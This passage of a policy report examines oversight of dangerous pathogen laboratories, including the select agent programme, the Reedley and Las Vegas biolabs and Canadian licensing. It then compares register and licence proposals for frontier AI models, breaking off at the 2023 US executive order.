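The university must wait for a decision at most of these stages, so its "registration" is a licence. The programme can suspend all or part of the registration when a violation endangers people, animals or plants, and revoke it if the university will not or cannot comply. The U.S. Code also allows civil fines of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution.

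A hospital laboratory does not need a certificate to test a patient's sample that unexpectedly turns out to contain anthrax, because nobody knows what is in the sample until it is tested. Once the laboratory finds anthrax, it must report it and then destroy the sample, transfer it to a registered laboratory, or register to keep it. The programme received 1,484 reports of this kind in 2024.

A lapse in government funding limited the programme's operations from 1 October to 12 November 2025. A laboratory that needs a new certificate or transfer approval during such a lapse must wait until officials return.

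### What the figures show

The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) published its annual report for 2024 in September 2025, and it appears to be the latest full set of figures:

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered institutions at the end of the year | 230 |
| Institutions registered for Tier 1 agents | 119 |
| People approved for access at the end of the year | 8,902 |
| People refused access | 18 |
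| Inspections | 196 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |
| Institutions referred for possible fines | 1 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |

The 273 releases are less alarming than they look. The programme says nobody fell ill from any of them. Unregistered laboratories reported 190, presumably often because staff had opened a patient's sample on an ordinary bench before they knew what it contained. Registered institutions reported the other 83, and 69 of their workers received monitoring or treatment.

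It also says that since it began in 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among staff and no reported illness or death among the public. This wording does not rule out staff who fell ill and recovered, but it is still a good record for more than twenty years of work with some of the world's most dangerous organisms. It is harder to say how much the licence contributed, because laboratories also have their own reasons to avoid infecting people.

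Of the nine losses, the institution recovered one, and the programme attributed the other eight to poor record keeping. Typically, staff had used up or destroyed a vial without updating the inventory. That explanation is plausible, but a theft could look the same to officials. The absence of reported thefts is also weak evidence that none occurred, because a scientist could grow a second culture and take it home, leaving the original vial in the freezer.

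The lack of suspensions could mean that laboratories comply or that the programme is reluctant to punish them. The programme prefers to work with institutions that have serious problems, and they can volunteer for a corrective action plan under close monitoring. An institution that declines generally has 30 days to fix the problems or risk suspension or revocation. Two institutions were on such plans in 2024. The one institution that the programme referred for possible fines had broken the inventory and records rules.

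Outsiders cannot easily settle the question. Congress exempted the register, incident notifications and identifying details in some inspection reports from freedom-of-information requests, so that nobody could use them to find a target. As a result, most of the public evidence about the programme's performance comes from the programme itself.

### How often inspectors come

The average interval between inspections in 2024 was about 14 months, based on 196 inspections across 230 institutions, compared with 9 to 13 years for domestic food facilities. The licence keeps the number of sites small enough to make this frequency possible.

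The average slightly overstates the programme's oversight of registered laboratories, because some of the 196 visits were to new applicants or concerned a single proposed change. At one visit every 14 months, the chance that inspectors arrive during a six-week forbidden experiment is about one in ten. If only the comprehensive inspection, typically held every three years, would uncover the experiment, the chance is about one in 26. Advance warning would lower these odds. The programme makes unannounced visits, but it also uses its computer system to schedule inspections and show laboratories in advance what inspectors will assess.

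In June, the Federal Select Agent Program (2026) published a summary of its inspection reports for 2025. It issued 164 final reports that year, including seven for inspections in 2024, and had yet to finish 12 reports on December inspections. If each inspection produces one report, there were about 169 inspections in 2025. If the number of institutions stayed at 230, the average interval between inspections would have grown to roughly 16 months. The 14 per cent drop in inspections is close to the share of the year that the funding lapse took up, so the lapse may explain most of it.

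Inspectors found two problems in 2025 serious enough to demand immediate action, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. The institutions learned of them within eight business days. Laboratories received their final reports in 19 business days on average, and 88 per cent of the reports met the 30-day target, down from 100 per cent in each of the previous three years.

### Who inspects the inspectors' own laboratories

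In October 2017 GAO published a review of the programme. For the review, GAO convened experts with help from the National Academies, interviewed officials and laboratory staff, read the programme's documents, and looked at how other countries and other hazardous industries handle oversight. It judged the programme against five elements of effective oversight: independence, the ability to carry out reviews, technical expertise, transparency and the power to enforce.

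GAO found that CDC and APHIS ran both the programme and some of the laboratories it regulated. They had tried to reduce this conflict of interest, for example by having APHIS lead inspections of CDC's laboratories. But they had mostly acted after others raised concerns, and had not formally assessed the risks of the arrangement. GAO identified a risk of bias but did not show that inspectors had been lenient with their colleagues.

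That risk is greatest where the pathogens are most dangerous. Federal institutions made up only 13 per cent of those registered in 2024, but five of the eight approved for work at biosafety level 4.

GAO also found that inspections might not focus on the riskiest activities, partly because the programme had never formally worked out which those were. Experts and laboratory staff complained that inspectors spent a lot of time counting vials and checking inventories, which left less for safety. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an army site in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade, because its staff wrongly believed they had killed the spores. Inventory checks would not have prevented this, since even a perfect inventory would have listed the samples as dead.

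HHS and the Department of Agriculture agreed with GAO's recommendations. The programme now carries out "verification" inspections, which concentrate on the parts of a registration most likely to have compliance problems. These are not always the parts where the most harm could occur. CDC and APHIS still run the programme together.

In December 2022, Congress required HHS to tell two congressional committees within 72 hours when a federal laboratory reports a theft, loss or release, and to update them within another 14 days. This makes it harder for a department to keep quiet about an accident at its own laboratory, though it does not make the inspectors independent.

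### The Rocky Mountain case

The Rocky Mountain Laboratories in Hamilton, Montana, include a biosafety level 4 laboratory and belong to NIH, which like CDC is part of HHS. On 25 January 2026 two of the laboratories' virologists, Vincent Munster and Claude Kwe, landed in Detroit after a trip to the Republic of Congo, which had an outbreak of mpox (formerly monkeypox). Customs officers picked Kwe for a closer inspection because he seemed nervous and had an unusually large plastic case, according to Drew's *Two NIH scientists in Montana charged with ‘smuggling’ virus*.

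Prosecutors allege that the men told officers the case held diagnostics and testing equipment, when it contained 113 vials in polystyrene coolers. By June the FBI had tested 20 of the vials. Seventeen contained deactivated mpox virus, one contained chickenpox virus and two contained only human DNA, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Michigan's *Feds charge foreign nationals working at the National Institutes of Health* (2026). On 2 June the office announced charges of conspiracy to smuggle the virus into the country and making false statements. Neither man has been convicted, and both are presumed innocent.

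An indictment on similar charges followed on 20 August, according to *2 NIH Researchers Indicted for Smuggling Mpox DNA Samples into U.S* (tdefender, 2026), an article in a campaigning newsletter. The article says prosecutors allege that the men met in December and discussed bringing back about 100 samples of mpox DNA for sequencing.

A dozen scientists told reporters that any offence seemed to be over paperwork and had put nobody in danger, according to KFF Health News' *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them*. Several thought the samples were probably for developing diagnostic tests, which would make the men's answers to customs less clearly false. Daniel Jernigan, a former senior CDC official, said inactivated samples pose no risk but must travel with the right documents. He remembered reprimands for similar lapses, but no arrests. The charges came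 during a wider political campaign against virus researchers. An associate director at the laboratories called the accusations "not trivial", and both men are suspended while NIH investigates.

The charges do not include holding a select agent without a licence. Fortune (2026) reported that the first court filing gave no reason why the men might have wanted to bring the samples in.

### What staff could hide

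Even if a court acquits both men, the case shows a weakness in the licence. Inspectors check a laboratory's freezers against its inventory, so material that staff bring in without declaring it will not show up as missing. An inspector would have to notice an extra vial and ask what was in it. Undeclared material does occasionally come to light, and two of the programme's 14 notifications to the FBI in 2024 concerned select agents found outside registered rooms or absent from the inventory.

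Customs officers at Detroit found the vials because of a traveller's behaviour and luggage, but could not tell by looking whether the virus was live. The FBI had to test the vials in a laboratory, and more than four months after the stop it had tested fewer than a fifth of them. Federal rules require researchers to certify that a virus has been inactivated, but the army's anthrax shipments show that honest staff can be wrong about inactivation, and others could falsely certify a live virus in order to move it.

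Background checks offer little protection here because they look for criminals, drug users and suspected terrorists, whereas the likelier rule-breaker may be a respected scientist in a hurry. In June 2026 Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, released internal emails with a summary that treats the allegations as fact. In one email, from December 2021, Munster told colleagues he would arrange a shipment of the Omicron variant of COVID-19 without involving NIH's shipping office, because American researchers needed it urgently. According to the committee's *New Documents Show Years of Warnings and Workarounds* (2026), an official warned him in writing that this could lead to a congressional inquiry, and noted that Rocky Mountain had no approved shipping procedures on file. Paul's staff selected the emails, and they do not establish that anyone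 broke the select agent rules.

They do suggest that colleagues may know about a shortcut years before an inspector does. HHS and the Department of Agriculture both run confidential systems for reporting such concerns. Almost 9,000 people have access to select agents, but since 2015 these systems have received no more than five reports a year about the agents. There may be little to report, but staff may also fear for their careers or not know the systems exist.

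Inspectors could also check records that the researchers do not control. In April 2024, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Kwe wrote that he and his colleagues had just returned from Congo with DNA from mpox-positive samples. A related request to an NIH sequencing service listed 35 samples and was marked "Yes" for whether they contained or came from a select agent. DNA alone may not have needed the programme's approval, but an inspector who compared the sequencing requests with the laboratory's import papers would have known which 35 samples to ask about.

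## Laboratories that no register covers

The government runs the Rocky Mountain Laboratories, so officials know where to send an inspector, but they may not have the address of a private laboratory that holds no select agents and takes no federal research money. In December 2022 a local official in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose and, as a result, found an undeclared laboratory.

### How a laboratory can stay unknown

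Most American rules on dangerous research apply only when a laboratory holds a select agent or takes federal money. The US biosafety manual is still advisory, according to GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), and NIH's guidelines on genetic engineering bind only the institutions it funds for such work.

The government also reviews experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious, often called gain-of-function research of concern. These reviews cover work that federal agencies fund or carry out, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). In May 2025 the White House ordered stricter oversight of this research, and the following month NIH suspended its funding, which does not stop privately funded work.

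A start-up funded by investors could study tuberculosis in a rented unit without a select agent certificate, because the bacterium is not on the select agent list, and no grant would oblige it to follow NIH's guidelines. It may deal with other authorities over workplace safety or waste, but this does not produce a list of laboratories that handle pathogens. If it also accepted an NIH grant to modify a harmless microbe, it would have to follow NIH's guidelines for its genetic engineering, but the danger to its neighbours from tuberculosis would be the same.

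### Counting the laboratories

GAO's 2007 testimony to Congress, *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, reported that none of the 12 federal agencies that auditors asked was responsible for tracking the number of level 3 and level 4 laboratories in the country, and none knew the total. GAO later recommended that a single federal body evaluate these laboratories across the whole government. It repeated the recommendation in 2023, adding that the evaluations should include privately funded research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

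GAO reported that by December 2025 the government had still not done this. Federal departments had followed most of GAO's advice on pathogen research, carrying out 49 of the 58 recommendations it had made over the previous decade. The delay may be partly because a body that evaluates every department's laboratories and private ones would need powers that no single department has.

No international register exists either. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, cite a count by Muluneh and colleagues of 3,515 level 3 laboratories and 110 level 4 laboratories. About 47 per cent of the level 3 laboratories, or some 1,650, were in the United States. The Federal Select Agent Program regulated 230 institutions in 2024. One institution can have many laboratories, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they are consistent with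 many American laboratories being outside the programme.

Other counts give very different results:

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Muluneh and colleagues | Level 3 laboratories | 3,515 in 149 countries |
| CSET, 2022 | Level 3 laboratories mentioned in published papers | Found in 57 countries |
| Muluneh and colleagues | Level 4 laboratories | 110 in 34 countries |
| Global Biolabs, 2023 | Level 4 laboratories, working or under construction | 69 in 27 countries |
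| World Health Organization | Level 4 laboratories | 43 |
| GAO, 2026 | Places with a working level 4 laboratory | 19 countries and Taiwan |

The search method explains some of the differences. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched a database of biomedical papers, according to *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness*. Such a search finds universities, which publish a lot, but misses companies that keep their results secret. CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* presents the search as a first step, because nobody had a comprehensive list.

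Garbuglia and colleagues found three different counts of Level 4 laboratories in the United States from 2007 and 2008: twelve, eleven and five. The twelve included three under construction and two unconfirmed, and the eleven included four under construction. Without those, both totals fall to seven, two more than the five that GAO reported. Level 4 laboratories, the most secure kind, should be the easiest to count because they are few, expensive and conspicuous. If experts could not agree on how many there were in one country, the figure of 3,625 for the whole world is probably a rough estimate.

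### Rules on paper

For its 2026 comparison, GAO took ten components of good practice from the US biosafety manual, such as assessing risks, training staff and keeping an inventory, and looked for them in the published documents of ten other G20 members.

Canada's documents were comparable on all ten. Those of Australia, China, the European Union, India and Mexico were at least somewhat comparable on all ten, while Britain's matched eight, South Africa's seven and the African Union's six. Japan's matched none, but this is weak evidence about its laboratories because GAO left out documents that cover only genetically modified organisms, as two of Japan's do. Japanese officials said that research institutes generally take those two into account for other work too.

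GAO then looked for the extra precautions that American rules require for select agents and certain risky experiments. Only Australia, Canada and China had comparable language for most of them. GAO did not examine whether any government enforces its rules, so a country could score highly without enforcing them.

None of the ten components requires anyone to tell the government that a laboratory exists, so a country could match all ten and still not know where its laboratories are. The United States, whose manual supplied the components, is in roughly this position.

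### The warehouse in Reedley

Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen, ran a company in Fresno called Universal Meditech that sold medical test kits. In 2022 a customer sued it, and the court ordered an inspection. According to KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty*, the inspectors found an unsanitary warehouse and several refrigerators holding pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers. Zhu moved the business to Reedley, a town of about 25,000 people half an hour away, and renamed it Prestige Biotech.

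Extending the duty to register to everyone who held pathogens might have helped at this point, because the inspectors could have checked the register for Universal Meditech and reported that it was missing. Instead, their findings seem to have been used mainly as evidence in a customer's lawsuit over faulty tests.

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, who enforced Reedley's building code, noticed a foul smell and a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that was supposed to be vacant. Inside she found about 1,000 laboratory mice, vials with labels such as "Malaria", "COVID-19" and "HIV", a refrigerator labelled "Ebola", and people packing pregnancy tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California*.

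Zhu would almost certainly not have registered the warehouse. He had changed the company's name to escape a lawsuit, and he later gave federal investigators a false name for himself. But a register can be useful even when an offender stays off it. Harper could have looked up the address that afternoon and found no entry, which, together with the labels, would have suggested an offence.

That could have shortened the next stage. Local officials did not carry out a search warrant until 16 March 2023, about three months later, according to Blaze Media's *Chinese fraudster convicted for ripping off Americans with bogus COVID tests* (2026). In April, a court issued another warrant, which the county health department needed to examine the contents and deal with the hazard. KVPR's *Few cities join Fresno County ordinance to regulate biolabs* (2026) dates the county's first attempts to get a warrant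 to March 2022, nine months before Harper's visit, but this may be a mistake for 2023.

Under *Barlow's*, a neutral inspection plan could have justified a warrant, but Fresno County had no such plan for private laboratories. It had to base its case on one building whose owners did not reply.

### Labels that nobody checked

The CDC concluded that the warehouse held at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including dengue, hepatitis B and C, herpes simplex and rubella viruses. But the Los Angeles Times reported that nobody ever tested the vials, so this conclusion presumably rests on the labels and other documents. A vial labelled "HIV" may have contained HIV, a harmless fragment of the virus for use in a test kit, or something else.

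Most of the named agents are not select agents, so Zhu would not have needed a licence for them. Ebola virus is a select agent, but the evidence that it was there is the label on a refrigerator. The list of 20 also mentions a "SARS coronavirus", which could mean the original SARS virus, a select agent, or the related virus that causes COVID-19, which is not. Only a test could have shown which one, if either, was there.

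Registration might have made one agency clearly responsible for finding out what was in the vials, though it would not have identified the contents itself. Nicole Zieba, Reedley's city manager, said the town received "such a poor response from the CDC" when it raised the alarm, according to CBS News' *Bio lab found in Las Vegas* (2026). County officials also blamed much of the delay on a lack of federal and state help. These complaints come from officials who had a difficult and expensive job, but the untested vials partly support them.

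Officials from 14 agencies spent 76 days inspecting and clearing the building, and Reedley paid more than $310,000 to destroy the biological material. That made the site safer but removed the evidence. A House of Representatives committee later reported more than $1.3 million in unexplained payments to Zhu from Chinese banks. Zhu's lawyer denies that Zhu worked for the Chinese government. If the committee is right to suspect a purpose beyond selling test kits, that purpose will be hard to prove without the vials.

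### The house in Las Vegas

On 31 January 2026, police searched a house in Las Vegas after a tip from someone who had worked there. In the locked garage they found refrigerators, a centrifuge and containers of unknown liquids, which the local sheriff said looked like the items from Reedley. Investigators sent more than 1,000 samples to a federal laboratory in Maryland. Nearly a month later, officials had not said what the samples contained.

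Property records link the house to a company that Zhu had registered under his alias, David He. Zhu had been in custody since 2023, and his lawyer denies that he was involved in any laboratory there. Police arrested the property manager, Ori Solomon, and accused him of improperly disposing of hazardous waste. Solomon also faces federal weapons charges.

A register of laboratories would probably have done little to reveal this one. Zhu had offered the house as security for his bail, so the court already had the address, and he had phoned the house about 400 times in a year. The authorities didn't know what was in the garage until someone who had been inside reported it. Letting cleaners, tenants and former employees report such things confidentially may do more to find hidden laboratories than any form operators have to fill in.

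KVPR contrasts the months of delay in Reedley with Las Vegas, where police acted within 24 hours of getting a warrant. The comparison is a little unfair to Reedley, because its officials spent much of their time trying to get a warrant. The Las Vegas police also knew about Reedley and could guess what they might find.

### What the jury decided

On 5 May 2026 a federal jury in Fresno convicted Zhu on 12 counts: one of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, eight of wire fraud, two of distributing adulterated and misbranded medical devices, and one of making a false statement to the FDA. He had imported faulty COVID-19 tests from China and told customers that they were American-made and FDA-authorised. He sold more than a million of them for $3.8 million and faces up to 31 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted* (2026).

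None of the charges concerned the pathogens, as Zieba pointed out in ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). Yet local headlines often describe Zhu as convicted of running an illegal laboratory, including the one on the latest report of his case, KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). In late October the court scheduled his motion for a new trial for 16 November and his sentencing for 14 December.

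A law requiring registration of pathogens would have given prosecutors another possible charge. To prove it, though, they would have had to show that Zhu held a pathogen the law covered, and nobody had tested the vials before officials destroyed them. Such a law would also need a procedure for sampling what inspectors find and storing the samples safely until a trial.

The authorities also knew something about the company. Prosecutors said it had approval to import pregnancy tests and disguised the COVID-19 tests as pregnancy tests. An official who looked it up would have found a supplier of medical kits and had no reason to ask about mice or malaria.

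### Forgotten vials

Some people hold unregistered pathogens without knowing it. In 2014, vials dating from 1946 to 1964 were found in an unsecured FDA storage area on NIH's campus in Bethesda, Maryland. Garbuglia and colleagues report that some contained the smallpox virus, which only two laboratories may hold under international agreement, and that others had no label.

The select agent rules had applied to smallpox for more than a decade by then, and the FDA and NIH are both federal agencies with every reason to comply. Registration failed because it depends on holders knowing what they have. A registered institution must now audit its stored select agents when it moves a collection or when a senior researcher arrives or leaves, because those are the times when someone is most likely to leave a box behind. But these audits cover only collections already on the inventory, so someone has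 to open every old freezer and read the labels to find a box that predates the rules.

Searching an institution's own stores is easier to organise than searching for a hidden laboratory, because the staff have nothing to gain from hiding what they find. A new register could start with a period in which institutions search their stores and report what they find without penalty. Food businesses originally had about two months to register, which would probably be too short for a university with thousands of freezers.

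### A county ordinance, a Senate bill and an NIH draft

In January 2024, Fresno County passed its own law requiring annual inspections of private laboratories and giving county health officials wider powers to enter them. The county had no regular inspection programme of this kind in 2022, and the law could make a warrant easier to get.

Cities have to join the scheme separately, and by February 2026 only five of the county's 15 had done so. Nathan Magsig, a county supervisor, told KVPR that the result was "almost a patchwork" and called for federal regulation. An operator can easily move from one city to the next, as Zhu had already done. Officials also can't make annual visits to laboratories they don't know about.

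The U.S. Senate's *Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2026* (S. 4227) would require anyone who sells, lends or gives away certain pathogens to keep an electronic logbook. Before each transfer, the buyer would have to show photo identification and state where the pathogen will be kept and what it is for. The distributor would have to check these details and keep each entry for at least three years. Senators Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada and Jim Banks of Indiana introduced the bill on 26 March 2026, and the Senate referred it to its health committee.

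The logbook would apply to pathogens in risk group 3 or above. Risk groups rank organisms by the harm they can do. Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious, group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease that may be treatable, and group 4 agents cause serious or lethal disease that usually has no treatment. The bill leaves out select agents because another law already covers them.

Officials could audit a logbook only when they had cause to believe someone had broken the law, a limit much like the suspicion test for food records. The logbook would also miss anyone who grew a pathogen from a patient's blood, since there would be no sale to record.

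The food register suggests a way to strengthen S. 4227. Foreign companies had to join that register to get their goods across the border. If distributors could send pathogens only to registered laboratories, honest buyers would have a strong reason to register, and dishonest ones would have to deceive the seller as well as the government. The bill requires the buyer's address but creates no register to check it against.

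Its other main proposal is a study of whether to build a database of high-containment laboratories for federal, state and local officials, listing each laboratory's owner, address, licences and violations. A single federal body would evaluate these laboratories regularly, much as GAO has long recommended. It would also conduct the study and run a team to answer local officials' questions. Such a team could have helped Zieba, who said that Reedley "really had to go it alone".

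The database would probably not have included the Reedley warehouse. The bill defines a high-containment laboratory as one suitable for work at level 3 or above, and a warehouse with nearly 40 household refrigerators is not suitable for such work. A register based on the quality of the building will tend to leave out the laboratories that did not take precautions.

NIH released a draft biosafety policy in August 2026. NIH influences laboratories mainly through funding, so such a policy may improve practice at universities but is unlikely to affect a company whose income comes from selling test kits.

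### Lists and risk groups

Canada relies less on a short list of the most feared organisms. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, a laboratory generally needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada to work with any human pathogen in risk groups 2 to 4. The Act lists many of these pathogens by name, but it also covers unlisted pathogens that meet the definition of a risk group. Staff who handle the agents that pose the greatest security risk also need a security clearance.

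The difference is clear from some of the agents that officials named at Reedley:

| Agent | US select agent licence | Logbook under S. 4227 | Canadian licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola virus | Required | Not covered, because it is a select agent | Required |
| HIV and tuberculosis | Not required | Covered, as risk group 3 | Required |
| Hepatitis B and C, herpes simplex and rubella viruses | Not required | Not covered, as risk group 2 | Required |

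Someone like Zhu would not have applied for a Canadian licence either. But if inspectors had found him with live hepatitis virus, holding it without a licence would have been a violation, whether or not the virus was on a list of potential weapons.

The drawback of this approach is that it covers far more people than the short American list does. Risk group 2 includes *Salmonella* and many other microbes that hospitals and universities handle every day. The authority must process all their applications, and inspectors responsible for thousands of ordinary laboratories may have less time for the few that could start an epidemic.

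A list is also easier to follow. A laboratory manager can check in a minute whether a virus is on it, but assigning an unfamiliar virus to a risk group takes expertise, and the person deciding may prefer the answer that involves less paperwork.

Lists work worst for engineered pathogens. Suppose a researcher with private funding alters a common cold virus so that it causes severe pneumonia. The select agent rules cover modified versions of listed agents, but the cold virus is not listed. The researcher could hold the new virus without a licence until the government amended the list. Under Canada's rules, the laboratory would already need a licence for the original virus, and the altered virus would belong in a higher risk group as soon as it met that group's definition.

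Even so, the Canadian system relies on the researcher to recognise the danger. If she expects the change to make the virus milder, she may prepare for a group 2 organism and learn that it is more dangerous only when a colleague falls ill. Both systems work better when somebody reviews the experiment before it starts, as British officials do for the riskier kinds of genetic modification.

Mirror bacteria are a harder case because nobody has made one yet. They would be built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. In 2024 a group of scientists warned that human immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria and that natural predators might not keep them in check.

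The US government could add mirror bacteria to its list, but a duty that begins when a laboratory possesses them would begin too late. Risk groups have a similar problem, because they sort organisms largely by the disease they are known to cause, and mirror bacteria have never existed. A laboratory could therefore argue in good faith that its project did not belong in any of the higher groups.

A rule for this kind of work would need a trigger earlier in the process, such as an attempt to build a mirror cell that can copy itself. If the rule applied only once a cell was nearly complete, officials would have very little time to review the notice. However, a rule that covered all chemistry involving mirror-image molecules would fill the register with harmless projects. Chemists already make individual mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them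 down slowly.

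## What AI developers would register, and when they would give notice

A rule on mirror bacteria would have to apply before anyone had a finished cell, and a rule on AI models has a similar timing problem. Developers train a frontier model for weeks or months, using computers to adjust billions of numbers called weights. They may then use the model in-house for months before selling access. Legislators have to decide when the developer must notify the state and what it must report.

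### Four things a register could list

| What the register lists | Possible trigger | What officials learn | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Training a frontier model while earning more than a set revenue | Who is responsible and whom to call | Pay for the work with investors' money and earn little |
| The data centre | Computing capacity above a set level | Where someone could train a large model | Use several smaller sites, or rent computers abroad |
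| The training run | Planning or starting a run above a set amount of computing | That a more capable model may be coming, and when | Underestimate the run, or train a small model on a large one's answers |
| The model | Finishing or releasing it | What it can do and what it is for | Keep it in-house, or call a new version a minor update |

Companies are the easiest to list, because few can afford to train a frontier model. But a company's entry, much like one in the food register, would show officials whom to call but not what the company was training at the time.

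A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a big building and a lot of electricity. Its capacity is a poor guide to its use, though, because the same machines can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. The owner may also be a cloud company that rents out the machines without knowing what its customers do with them.

Notice of a planned training run gives the earliest warning, but it can be hard to say where a run ends. Developers measure computing in operations, each a single arithmetic calculation. Suppose the reporting threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵, so it has nothing to report. Six months later it uses another 3 × 10²⁵ operations to improve the same model, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. New York's law would then cover the developer because it counts the later work, but a law that counted only the first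 run would not.

An entry for a finished model can contain the most information, because it can include test results, but developers would also file it last. China's algorithm register accepts basic details up to ten days after publication. That may be early enough for its main purpose, managing AI's influence on public opinion, but it would be too late to prevent an accident.

The food rules pair a register of sites with a notice for each shipment. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a register of companies with a notice for each large training run.

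### Why computing thresholds age

Laws often use the amount of computing used in training as the trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) would prefer to judge models by testing what they can do, but considered the tests of the time inadequate. They suggest separate thresholds for computing, the number of weights and the amount of training data instead. They would also watch for specialised models in fields such as biotechnology.

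A fixed computing threshold covers more developers every year. The computing used to train models has grown more than fourfold a year since 2017, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models. At that rate, a developer whose largest run is a tenth of the threshold will cross it in about 20 months. No model had passed 10²⁶ operations when McKernon and colleagues wrote in September 2024. New York now uses the same threshold, and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register.

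The same threshold can also miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved each year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take only 5 × 10²⁵ in 2028, half the threshold. A developer could also train a small model on the answers of a large one, and New York's definition does not mention the computing that produced those answers.

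These problems call for opposite corrections, since raising the threshold spares developers whose models have become ordinary and lowering it catches the efficient ones. A legislature can let an agency change the threshold by regulation, as the EU has done, but the agency still has to decide whether to raise or lower it. It may do better to add a separate threshold for the models that worry it most. The 2023 US executive order on AI set a threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, that was a thousand times lower than its general one.

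### Registration without permission

In July 2023 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a short proposal by Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023). They argued that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose. They wanted developers to describe each large model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities to a secure government office. The threshold for registration would be slightly above the abilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The developer would keep the model itself and its training data.

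The proposal would also make it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. Customers could ask a developer for proof of registration, much as American importers need a food factory's registration number. Hadfield and colleagues expected most of those who complied to mean no harm, so evading registration could itself give investigators reason to look more closely.

This is a strong incentive for a company that sells its model, but a weaker one for a company that has not started selling. A developer that uses a new model only in its own offices has no customers who would ask for proof. The article says governments should find out who is training the most advanced models, but it sets no deadline during training, and the ban would apply to deployment and use.

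Penalties for inadequate or deceptive disclosure would include removing the model from the register. Since nobody could then lawfully use the model, removal would amount to a ban. That is harsher than the food rules, under which bad paperwork alone cannot justify a suspension. The power to remove models would give officials some of the power of a licensing authority, although they would have no safety standard to apply.

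McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, developed the idea in more detail a year later. Developers would register a model before deployment and check the entry twice a year. They would report the facts listed in the Carnegie proposal, along with the model's general design, training hardware, security, test results and how they monitor it after release. Developers that failed to comply would pay a fine set as a percentage of their annual turnover. To limit the paperwork, developers could group related models into families and keep full entries only for the most capable.

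They reject licensing for now. A licensing authority needs to know what makes a product safe, and they think AI safety tests, security practices and incident reporting were too immature to provide standards. Licensing would also cost companies and officials more and would probably delay releases. They think running a register would give officials the expertise to write better rules later, possibly including licences.

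Both works cite existing registers as precedents, including those for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. That example does not fit well, because those laboratories need a licence. The FDA's food register, which McKernon and colleagues also cite, is closer to what they propose.

A register of this kind would hold secrets that competitors would like to know, such as how a rival trained its model. McKernon and colleagues warn that someone who lacks the knowledge or tools to build a model safely could use the same information to build one. They recommend collecting only what officials need and keeping it secure. If a filing leaked, the date and size of a planned run might tell a competitor when to expect a new product, but a description of the training method could help it build one. An early notice could therefore give only the date and size of the run, and officials could read the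 rest on the developer's premises.

### The case for approval

*Certified Safe* proposes a licence instead, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer planning a training run above a high computing threshold would need authorisation before starting. It would have to give the regulator details of the model, a timetable, an estimate of how the model's abilities would grow, and proof of the agreed safety and security measures.

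The regulator would monitor the training and, during it, agree with the developer on what the developer had to demonstrate about the model before release, and with which experiments. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would verify the results. If the model passed, the regulator would set conditions for its release and for precautions afterwards.

The argument in *Certified Safe* relies on the records of two American regulators. When the paper was published, US commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010, despite more than ten million flights a year. Drug approval began after a company sold a liquid medicine in 1937 that it had checked for flavour, appearance and smell but not for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale, but gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug.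 British officials have a similar period, 45 days, to object to a laboratory's first class 2 project. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, Congress gave the FDA 180 days and required trials of whether drugs worked.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges that aircraft engineers know much more about why aeroplanes crash than anyone knows about how a future AI model might cause a catastrophe. Two of the five main difficulties it lists are writing a complete set of requirements and designing experiments that reliably test them. The others are developers using a model internally without permission, the weakness of computing thresholds and the burden on American companies.

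The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. *Certified Safe* says that better tests and clear conditions for release are urgent, because approval could not work well without them, and McKernon and colleagues accept that a register might lead to licences. They differ more over when oversight should begin. If developers register models just before release, training and internal use go unsupervised. *Certified Safe* argues that any regulation should also cover early development, partly because someone could steal the weights before release.

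A legislature could act on that point without requiring a licence. If developers had to give notice of a planned training run, officials could ask about security before there were any weights to steal, even if nobody could yet say what test the finished model should pass.

### An American duty that lasted fifteen months

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War emergency law, to collect information from AI companies. Companies developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report their training plans, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired a large cluster of connected computers in a data centre also had to report its location and computing power.

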